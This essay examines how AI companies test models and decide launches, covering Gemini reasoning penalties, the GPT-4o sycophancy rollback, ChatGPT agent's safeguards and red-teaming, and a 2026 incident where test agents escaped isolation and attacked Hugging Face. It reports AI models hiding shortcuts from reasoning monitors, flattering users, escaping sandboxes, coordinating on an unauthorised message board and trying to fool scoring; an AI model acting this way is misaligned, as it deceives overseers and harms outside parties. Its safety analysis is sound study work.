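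Companies now publish more about both their models' dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on the model's dangerous capabilities, on which harmful requests its safeguards cover, and on how well they withstand jailbreaks. OpenAI explains that experts could jailbreak GPT-5.5 itself into giving biological help, but that a separate classifier caught the most serious cases. OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's highest cybersecurity scores without the product's safeguards, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

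These pairs of results are hard to combine. Astra's capability scores and refusal rate come from different tests, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure how much danger the mitigations removed. Running the same requests on the same model with the safeguards off and then on would measure that directly. Microsoft's Phi-3 figures came from this kind of comparison, and a product team can do the same for any single fix.

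### How a fix can hide a fault

A fix can improve the measurement while the behaviour gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's account of the model, gives an example involving shortcuts, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task intended. For instance, a model asked to write a program might detect which inputs the checker uses and return the expected answers only for those.

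Models often mention a shortcut in their written reasoning before taking it, which gives developers a simple way to find shortcuts. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. The model could then reduce the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run only by reading the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty worked.

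Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 1,000 at the start of training became 1,260 by the end. On this rough estimate, shortcuts the model didn't mention quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. Those it did mention fell from 888 to about 801, a drop of only a tenth and much less than the drop in hacking-related terms suggests.

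Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The evidence comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs. The direction of the effect is easy to believe, because training strengthens whatever lowers the penalty.

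In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain that Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning because Google DeepMind's safety team wants to keep that reasoning readable. A model can leave things out of its reasoning on easy tasks and still succeed, so the text is often a poor guide to its thinking. On hard tasks, it needs to work through the problem in writing, so the text has to contain relevant information. Penalising certain thoughts could make the text less informative on these hard tasks, where developers rely on it most.

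The same thing can happen with simpler fixes. Suppose the team behind the email assistant trains it to stop writing "I have forwarded your messages as instructed" and then checks the fix by searching for that sentence. The assistant could keep forwarding messages without saying so. The team should instead count the emails that leave the account. Google's prompt-injection tests similarly scored Gemini on what it sent, not on how it described its actions.

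A team should therefore choose at least one measure that records the harm itself and that the fix does not act on directly. Google could detect the silent shortcuts because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. If two measures that used to move together diverge, as the vocabulary and the solutions did here, the team should treat the fault as unresolved until it knows why they diverged.

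## Deciding whether to launch

After the retests, the company holds its launch review and decides whether to accept the residual risk. For the wellbeing chatbot, the reviewers might learn that 300 tries without a failure imply a failure rate of no more than about 1%, and have to decide whether that is low enough for grieving people.

### What reviewers read and who can say no

Under OpenAI's published procedure for the most severe risks, updated in 2025, its Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards before making a recommendation. The company's leadership may reject the group's advice, so the group cannot stop a launch by itself.

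OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles uncertain results. OpenAI starts with automated tests and adds evidence from expert red teaming and outside evaluations. It treats a model's test performance as the minimum the model can do, since users may later find ways to improve that performance. When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed a danger threshold, it has treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

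In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model and expanded testing because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after the further tests, it concluded that Astra did meet the "critical" threshold. Because the company had not waited for proof, it started on stronger safeguards more than three weeks sooner. It has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

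When OpenAI accepts a residual risk, it records why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding. For an email assistant, the reasoning could depend on the assistant being unable to send mail. A team that later adds sending would know that the old approval no longer applies. OpenAI sets no figure for an acceptable level of residual risk, so the decision still depends on the judgement of the people making it.

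Google reviews models and applications separately. Besides the Google DeepMind forum for models, it has a company-wide launch system for applications, central reviews by risk experts, and further forums for particular kinds of application. Google also has a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors, whose role it describes as giving perspectives and recommendations on the long-term risks of more general AI.

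Reviewing models and applications separately makes sense because the people who approve a model cannot foresee every inbox or bank account that someone will connect to it. But each group of reviewers may assume that the other has dealt with a problem, such as a model's weakness against hidden instructions, so someone needs to tell the application's reviewers about the model's known faults. OpenAI's framework focuses on models and on severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Most chatbot faults are far less severe, and OpenAI reviews them through its ordinary process for product updates.

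### Choices between yes and no

Reviewers can often reduce the risk by changing the launch.

| Choice | When it helps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The team knows which repair or test it would finish in the extra time | A rival may release first |
| Smaller release | The team needs evidence from real use and can withdraw the product | The first users bear the risk, and rare faults may not appear |
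| Fewer features | One ability causes much of the risk | The product is less useful, and the team will want to restore the ability |
| Restricted access | An ability is useful to some people and dangerous in the hands of others | Legitimate users have to apply and wait |

Companies can also combine these choices. Microsoft gave Copilot Cowork a smaller release through an early-access programme, and OpenAI limited ChatGPT agent's features.

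A small release can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. The developer also has to be able to detect harm and reverse the release. A developer that publishes a model for download can do neither reliably, so it needs stronger evidence before launch.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update made the model sycophantic, or too quick to agree with users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's unusually frank account of how the update passed review.

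The fault began in training. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers, and their relative weights determine what the model learns. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

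An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the frank answer scores 1 point higher overall. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer scores half a point higher, even though the scores from each signal are the same as before.

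OpenAI then checked the combined model in four ways. Evaluations of ability, usefulness and personality generally looked good. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, with some tests of high-stakes topics such as suicide. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Expert staff also spent time talking to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

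None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the launch process did not include their work.

OpenAI decided to launch because users in the trial had responded well. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback.

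### Why the testers' warning lost

The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of ratings as one of its measures, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well. The testers' impressions came from a different source, so they deserved more weight than a second measure of what users liked.

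But none of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, which was the fault. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. When testers report only that something feels off, reviewers don't get a failure rate, a described harm or a person responsible for fixing it. The reviewers could compare the A/B result with earlier updates, but they had no similar way to weigh the testers' feeling.

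Anyone who wanted to delay the launch also had to justify the delay. OpenAI recalls asking whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It could have asked instead whether anyone had explained what the testers were noticing. The company had expected a subtle update and did not announce it in advance, so a long investigation probably seemed excessive.

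A team in this position could spend a few days testing the impression. It could write 100 messages in which a user is plainly wrong or proposes something reckless, such as leaving a job after one argument, and count how often the old and new versions agree. If the new version agreed much more often, reviewers would have a number to weigh against the A/B result; otherwise, they could launch with more confidence. Not every vague complaint should stop a release, though. OpenAI doesn't say how many earlier updates turned out fine after testers disliked them, so it is hard to know how reliable the testers' instincts were.

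### What OpenAI made launch-blocking

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It had previously used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B test results look good, and to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, try some updates with volunteers first, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

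OpenAI has since added the missing test for sycophancy, and the GPT-5 system card from August 2025 includes the results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes the company's current methods as fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. All of these could reveal a sycophantic model, but outsiders cannot learn from a list of measurements what result would stop a launch.

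The release of GPT-5.5 gives some reason to doubt how strictly OpenAI applies the new rule, because the model did worse than GPT-5.4 on tests for lying about an impossible task and on tests of self-harm conversations. Reviewers may have examined these declines and judged them acceptable. The rule allows this, since it treats deception as a possible reason to block a launch but does not require every worse score to block one. Without seeing the written reasons for the decision, outsiders can confirm that OpenAI now measures more behaviour, but not that it gives the results more weight.

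### METR's objection that launch is too late

A launch review addresses only the risks that begin when the public can use a model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that many safety policies put their main check too late. It notes that testing before sale works for cars and toys because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger people outside the laboratory while it is still being developed there.

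METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before its public launch. Thieves could steal it and use it without the product's safeguards. Employees could misuse it in secret. Or the model could pursue unintended goals during training or while staff are using it. METR recommends testing for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread use inside the company, and putting more effort into internal monitoring, security and openness about unreleased models. It accepts that testing before public launch prevents many harms and should continue.

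Companies have not always finished external safety tests before using a model internally. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer said that outside testers had finished only after broad internal deployment. Another said that the external tests on hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) were complete before broad internal deployment, but that some other external tests were not.

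OpenAI faced this problem in 2026 with a model designed to work alone for long periods, to which staff had limited, monitored access. In one case, they told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and also posted them on a public website, because its task instructions called for that. Earlier models had given up at such barriers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor, so it restored limited access.

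Starting with a few monitored users let OpenAI find the problem early, and OpenAI presents this as a success for gradual release. But the model had already acted on the outside world without approval, in this case by publishing a technique for training small models that other developers then used. The case therefore supports both METR's view that internal use needs its own review and OpenAI's view that tests alone would not have been enough.

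### The breach at OpenAI and Hugging Face

A much more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The models, running as agents, escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no public launch review would have covered that model.

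The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had set up an unauthorised message board to share discoveries. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research counted 1,200 agents that used the board and about 700 that joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

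People at OpenAI had seen warnings well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide the evaluation can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage that the agents caused, OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and later resumes the tests |
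| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents are responsible |

Resuming the tests in July was in effect a launch decision, because it gave powerful models another chance to act. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although colleagues had seen it in May. The warning did not reach them in a form they could use, unlike with GPT-4o, where the people who decided received the warning but gave it too little weight.

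OpenAI had also left out safeguards that its customers would have had. In later tests, a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI also did not run its monitors for written reasoning during the original evaluations. It calculates that the current version of the monitors, which it improved after the incident, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Both findings come from OpenAI's own reconstruction.

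The breach confirms METR's main point, but following its recommendation to test earlier would not have prevented the attack, because the agents carried it out during a test. Evaluators have good reason to remove safeguards when they want to know what a model can do, as Bowen and colleagues recommend. But if the model can break out of its test environment, they first need strong isolation, monitoring and someone with the authority to stop the run. METR's advice on security and internal monitoring would have helped more than its advice on timing. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

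In response, OpenAI has moved its checks earlier. It now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in all training and testing that involves tools. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs continue. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. METR had asked for something close to this almost two years earlier.

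### Pressure to launch

A company earns nothing from a model it holds back, and its rivals keep releasing theirs. In April 2025, The Decoder cited reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". That is reasonable for standard evaluations, which computers can run in hours, but expert testers still need time to get used to a new model and work out what bothers them about it. The GPT-4o update passed its automated tests that same month, and only the people who had spent time with it noticed anything wrong.

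OpenAI also changed its rules that month so that it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder noted the condition that overall risk should not increase. The change is partly reasonable, because withholding a dangerous ability protects fewer people once anyone can get it elsewhere. But two companies could each cite the other's release to justify their own, and a company that wants to launch is poorly placed to judge whether its model adds to the risk.

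Google was criticized in the same period for publishing late. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and the model card, its version of a system card, some weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. Critics said the delay breached the company's commitments to openness. If Google's account is right, the delay did not make the model more dangerous. But people were using the model while outsiders had no test results to examine, and a release open to the public is not very restricted, even if it is called experimental.

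Companies sometimes accept a costly delay. OpenAI held back Astra and paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. But it acted after a public breach, while state attorneys general were asking for documents, so the delay is limited evidence of what it would do if only its own staff knew about a problem.

### Independence and the three dismissals

Outside investigators can reduce the influence of commercial pressure, although the company usually decides what they see. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the breach, gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' activity, including the models' unedited reasoning, and let them publish their own 91-page analysis. METR called this "an excellent precedent". The investigators found that the agents could already produce answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the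 scoring system, whereas most reports had said they were looking for the answers. However, OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July, which excluded the decisions of May and June, when staff missed or dismissed the early signs. The public depends on OpenAI's own report for an account of those decisions.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disagree, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Korbak said the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them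 for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI has not specified what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing what they believe is their job. A company has legitimate secrets, including details of security flaws that would help attackers.

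The researchers also fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. That would weaken launch reviews even if the dismissals were justified, because reviewers rely on employees to report doubts they cannot yet prove, like those of the GPT-4o testers. Companies could lower the risk by agreeing in writing, before an outside investigation begins, what staff may share with the investigators and who settles disputes. Employees would then know the limits, and the company could point to a specific term if someone broke it.

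## One launch from start to finish: ChatGPT agent in 2025

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which used its own computer to carry out tasks for ChatGPT subscribers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggests asking it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. The agent combined two earlier products: Operator, which clicked and typed on websites, and deep research, which read many web pages and wrote reports. It also had a terminal for running code, and it could connect to services such as Gmail and Google Drive to read a user's email and files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives enough detail to follow the product from design to release.

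### Designing for everyday risks

OpenAI listed three risks that came from the product's ability to act, and matched each with mitigations.

| Risk | Main mitigations |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a web page or file take over the agent | Training, monitors and filters, user confirmation, supervision on sensitive sites, limits on the terminal, no memory |
| The agent makes a mistake, such as buying the wrong product | User confirmation, supervision on sensitive sites |
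| The user asks for something harmful or forbidden | Trained refusals, supervision on sensitive sites, enforcement of the usage policy |

Several of these mitigations limited what the agent could do. ChatGPT can normally remember facts from earlier conversations, and an attacker could have used a prompt injection to make the agent send them those facts, so OpenAI turned memory off. Code in the terminal could fetch only images and certain datasets, such as official government statistics, because a program with unrestricted internet access could have uploaded the user's files. On sensitive sites, such as email or banking, the agent worked in "Watch Mode", which paused it if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI said it might revisit all three restrictions.

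Turning memory off is the strongest of the three, because an attacker cannot use hidden text to extract memories the agent doesn't have. Watch Mode is weaker because it can check that the user is still there, but not that the user would recognise a suspicious action.

### Where the agent did worse than Operator

OpenAI compared the agent with two versions of Operator, one built on its GPT-4o model and a later one built on o3. Higher scores are better.

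| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) | Operator (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on web pages | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Resists leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Resists fetching private data and leaking it | 67% | 75% | 58% |
| Asks the user before acting | 91.0% | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 98% | 92% |

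The agent did better than the newer Operator on only one of these tests. When an attack required it to fetch private data, it failed 33% of the time, compared with 25% for Operator. On high-stakes financial tasks, it failed 11% of the time, compared with 2% for Operator. The agent could also reach more private data than Operator, so each failure could do more damage.

The prompt-injection scores describe the model without the monitors and confirmations around it. OpenAI also says that its confirmation test underestimates how often the agent asked for confirmation. For the most serious actions, the agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. These points make the declines less alarming, but OpenAI doesn't explain what caused them or why it found them acceptable. Some other evidence was thin. The agent passed all eight tasks in which staff tested whether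 it would share sensitive data by mistake, but by the method used earlier for tests without failures, eight passes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%.

### Why OpenAI classified the agent as High in biology

A month before the launch, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) predicted that upcoming models would reach the "High" level in the company's safety framework. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help people with basic relevant training create a biological or chemical threat.

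The tests did not establish whether the agent had reached that level. OpenAI ran many of them on a version trained not to refuse. On questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, this version scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but below the median expert. On virology troubleshooting it did no better than earlier models, although all of them scored above the human average. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten hard questions that required an extensive search of the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

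Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with the agent. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, especially for people with laboratory experience. But it made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

Problems during testing added to the uncertainty. The product apparently changed while SecureBio was working through some of its questions, and the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches as it had before. It scored lower than o3 on those questions, but those scores are little evidence of what it could do when it worked properly.

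OpenAI acknowledged having no "definitive evidence" that the agent met the High threshold, but treated it as High anyway. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and the agent was slightly better. If a company compares each model only with the one before, its models can cross a threshold through a series of small improvements, none of which looks important.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised this decision in its *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. The agent was no better than earlier models at virology troubleshooting, which raises the question of whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. OpenAI says it had already put early versions of the same safeguards on o3 and other models that it considered below the threshold, which partly answers the question.

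### The biological safeguards

ChatGPT agent was the first product that OpenAI treated as High in biology, so OpenAI could no longer justify a release by the model's lack of ability and had to rely on safeguards. OpenAI and outside biosecurity specialists began with a threat model. They considered novices trying to make known biological threats, and experts who might use the agent to work faster or go further. They then mapped the steps these people would have to complete and looked for those where failure would stop or badly delay the attempt and where AI could help most.

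They concluded that an attacker would need to keep asking for help over weeks or months. OpenAI would therefore have time to notice the attacker and close the account, even if some early requests got through.

OpenAI then had to decide which answers to block. It divided biological content into three categories: work on weapons, which has hardly any legitimate use; detailed help with organisms that can spread, which vaccine researchers may also need; and general explanations. It trained the model to refuse weapons requests and to give only high-level answers where detailed help could be dangerous.

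In case the model answered anyway, two automated monitors checked all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. A fast classifier flagged content about biology, and a slower reasoning model then determined which category the agent's response belonged to and whether the user could see it. Running the slower model only on flagged content presumably saved money, because most requests don't involve biology.

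Account enforcement came after the monitors. OpenAI used automated systems and human reviewers to find and ban people seeking help with biological weapons, and said it might notify the police in extreme cases. It also tried to detect banned users who returned under other accounts. It planned a programme to give researchers at vetted institutions more detailed answers while still blocking weapons work.

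### What the specialists found

OpenAI explained before the launch that most people who are good at breaking safeguards cannot judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, and that most biologists have little practice at breaking safeguards. It used both groups for biological red teaming and paired them for the most sophisticated tests.

For one campaign, OpenAI recruited 16 people who had doctorates relevant to biosafety and had taken part in its earlier biological red teaming. They tested a version of the product with the trained refusals and early versions of the monitors. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and another 69 that they considered safe but worth reviewing. Those 69 included 25 cases of over-refusal, where the safeguards blocked harmless work.

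Of these 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. Before the launch, OpenAI either fixed each problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 16 it fixed, which matters because only a fix changes the product. The figures also don't measure how often attacks worked, since testers submitted only the conversations they thought worth reporting.

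FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent over two weeks. It found three weaknesses, each of which got past some of the defences but not all. It judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. But the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, and the system card calls this monitoring "a potential single point of failure".

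OpenAI also tested its account enforcement by running two days of the red teamers' traffic through the normal process. Every active tester went into the queue for high-risk cases, and staff banned the accounts. This is a good result, but the testers were sending many dangerous requests in a short time. An attacker who spread a few requests over several accounts would be harder to spot.

### The weekly cycle with the UK AI Security Institute

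The UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, at first on o3 with earlier versions of the safeguards. According to the system card, the institute found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of attacks and fixes, and these also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven. When it published the system card, OpenAI had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing, so the institute had not confirmed the final fixes.

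OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and the institute's testers could discuss a fault directly with the engineers who would repair it. OpenAI also built special test versions in response to the institute's findings. The work continued through the release of the agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and produced more than a dozen detailed reports.

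The reports led to several kinds of repair:

- Engineers changed the product itself.
- They corrected faults in how the system enforced OpenAI's policies.
- They gave the classifiers further training on particular weaknesses, and measured the monitors against the institute's universal jailbreaks.
- They closed gaps in the product's configuration through which harmful content could enter or leave without any monitor checking it.

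The institute found the configuration gaps because it tested the complete product as well as its parts.

The institute had far more access than an ordinary attacker. It could read OpenAI's internal policy and the monitors' written reasoning, use versions of the model without some of the usual guardrails, and switch off individual safeguards. OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the testers. This let the institute find faults much sooner than an outsider would have, and gave OpenAI the chance to repair them first. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms this in-depth access, but only OpenAI's account gives the results.

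### Reading the layers together

OpenAI also measured each safeguard separately. It counted how often the model, without help from the monitors, responded safely to prompts that the specialists had written to extract dangerous information. The agent did so 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the smaller o4-mini, which OpenAI did not consider High in biology. The share of unsafe answers therefore fell by almost half, from 22.1% to 12.1%. On a second set of prompts, which resembled risky requests from real users, the agent responded safely 96.9% of the time and o4-mini 90.5%.

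The monitors had to catch what the model let through. Recall and precision measure how well they did. Recall is the share of relevant content that a monitor catches, and precision is the share of flagged content that is relevant.

| Monitor | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier | Anything about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Dangerous biological content | 83.8% | 64.7% |

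The reasoning model missed about 16 of every 100 dangerous examples in its test. About 35 of every 100 examples it flagged were acceptable, and blocking such content would deny users legitimate answers. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more of the dangerous content.

Content reaches the reasoning model only if the classifier recognises it as biology, so the two monitors together would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, and miss about 20%. If ChatGPT agent answers 12.1% of the specialists' prompts unsafely and the monitors miss 20% of those answers, about 2.4% of the prompts would produce a dangerous answer that the user could see. This is a rough estimate, because the monitors' miss rate may be different for those answers.

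This calculation is wrong because the figures come from different tests. The 12.1% comes from the specialists' prompts. The classifier's recall comes from a sample that resembled ordinary traffic, and OpenAI had set its threshold to catch at least 95% of the biology there. The reasoning model's test consisted of difficult cases, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of it. What a reader needs to know is how often the monitors miss an answer when the model has already failed:

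*share of prompts with a visible dangerous answer = share the model answers unsafely × share of those answers that the monitors miss*

OpenAI does not report what share of the unsafe answers to the specialists' prompts the monitors miss, and it could be well above or below 20%. Suppose the specialists send 1,000 prompts and the model answers 121 unsafely. If the monitors miss 20% of these, about 24 get through. The monitors may miss more, because a disguise that hides a request's purpose from the model may also hide it from them. If they miss half, about 60 get through. If most of the 121 are plainly dangerous and the monitors miss only 5%, about 6 get through.

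Multiplying the layers' scores is even less useful against a deliberate attacker, because a universal jailbreak can defeat every layer at once. The individual scores still help developers decide which layer to improve, but testers can learn how well the layers work together only by attacking the complete product, as the specialists, FAR.AI and the institute did.

### The risks OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group read a longer internal version of this evidence and found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI acknowledged that someone might still find a universal jailbreak after launch. It accepted this risk because it expected such jailbreaks to be hard to find, expected to ban many of the people looking for them, and had a team ready to patch any that became known.

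OpenAI also considered whether someone could assemble dangerous knowledge from many harmless-looking answers. It judged this risk low because of a study in which people without a background in biology took one-hour quizzes on two biological threats. They took one quiz with search engines alone and the other with search engines and the agent, with its safeguards on. The average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it for one threat, and 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it for the other.

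The study is fairly good evidence that the agent did not greatly help these people in an hour, but OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect. If we treat the groups as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first topic runs from about 3 points worse with the agent to about 15 points better, so the agent might have helped moderately. A one-hour quiz also cannot show much about how the agent would help someone who collects information over several weeks, which is the behaviour OpenAI's threat model predicts.

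### Two faults in the released product

OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to the agent, and CAISI's experts later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session. The attacker could then have impersonated the user on other websites they had logged into.

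CAISI at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. It then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

A reviewer rating the vulnerabilities separately would probably have given each a low priority. The attack became serious only when people who understood ordinary software security worked with people who understood how to manipulate models. OpenAI's own tests had already shown some weakness in the second half of the chain, since the model failed a third of the time when hidden instructions told it to fetch and leak private data. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's work led to security improvements,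 but the success rate and repair time come from OpenAI.

OpenAI made the repair impressively fast, which was possible because it ran the product on its own servers. But the agent was already in public use, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it checked if anyone else had exploited the flaws. Several cybersecurity firms and OpenAI's own staff had tested the agent before launch, and none is known to have found this chain of flaws.

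OpenAI also invited vetted researchers to attack the biological safeguards after the launch. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the agent to answer ten dangerous questions. Testing began on 29 July, twelve days after the release, and participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement stopped them from publishing attacks that worked, but also from reporting how much effort they had spent without success.

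ChatGPT agent probably got less public use than OpenAI had expected. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* cites a report that four million paying subscribers used it each week at launch, but fewer than one million did within months. OpenAI has since withdrawn the agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work, according to its help page *ChatGPT agent*. Rare faults had fewer chances to appear with fewer people using the agent, so a lack of reported incidents would be only weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

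### How hard is the next fault to find?

OpenAI reports that it fixed all seven universal jailbreaks that the UK institute found and dealt with all 16 of the specialists' serious submissions. A critic could still object that nobody outside the company knows how long it would take to find an eighth jailbreak.

Two companies could each truthfully report that they had patched all seven jailbreaks their testers found, even if their products were not equally safe. Suppose the first company's testers needed about an hour for each jailbreak and were still finding new ones when their time ran out, while the second company's testers found the first in an hour but needed three weeks for the seventh. The second product is probably much safer.

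Later events partly support this objection. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with the same monitors, without retesting them for that model. The UK institute found a jailbreak that evaded every layer, despite the repairs OpenAI had made for the agent a few weeks earlier. OpenAI was still patching this jailbreak when it published GPT-5's system card.

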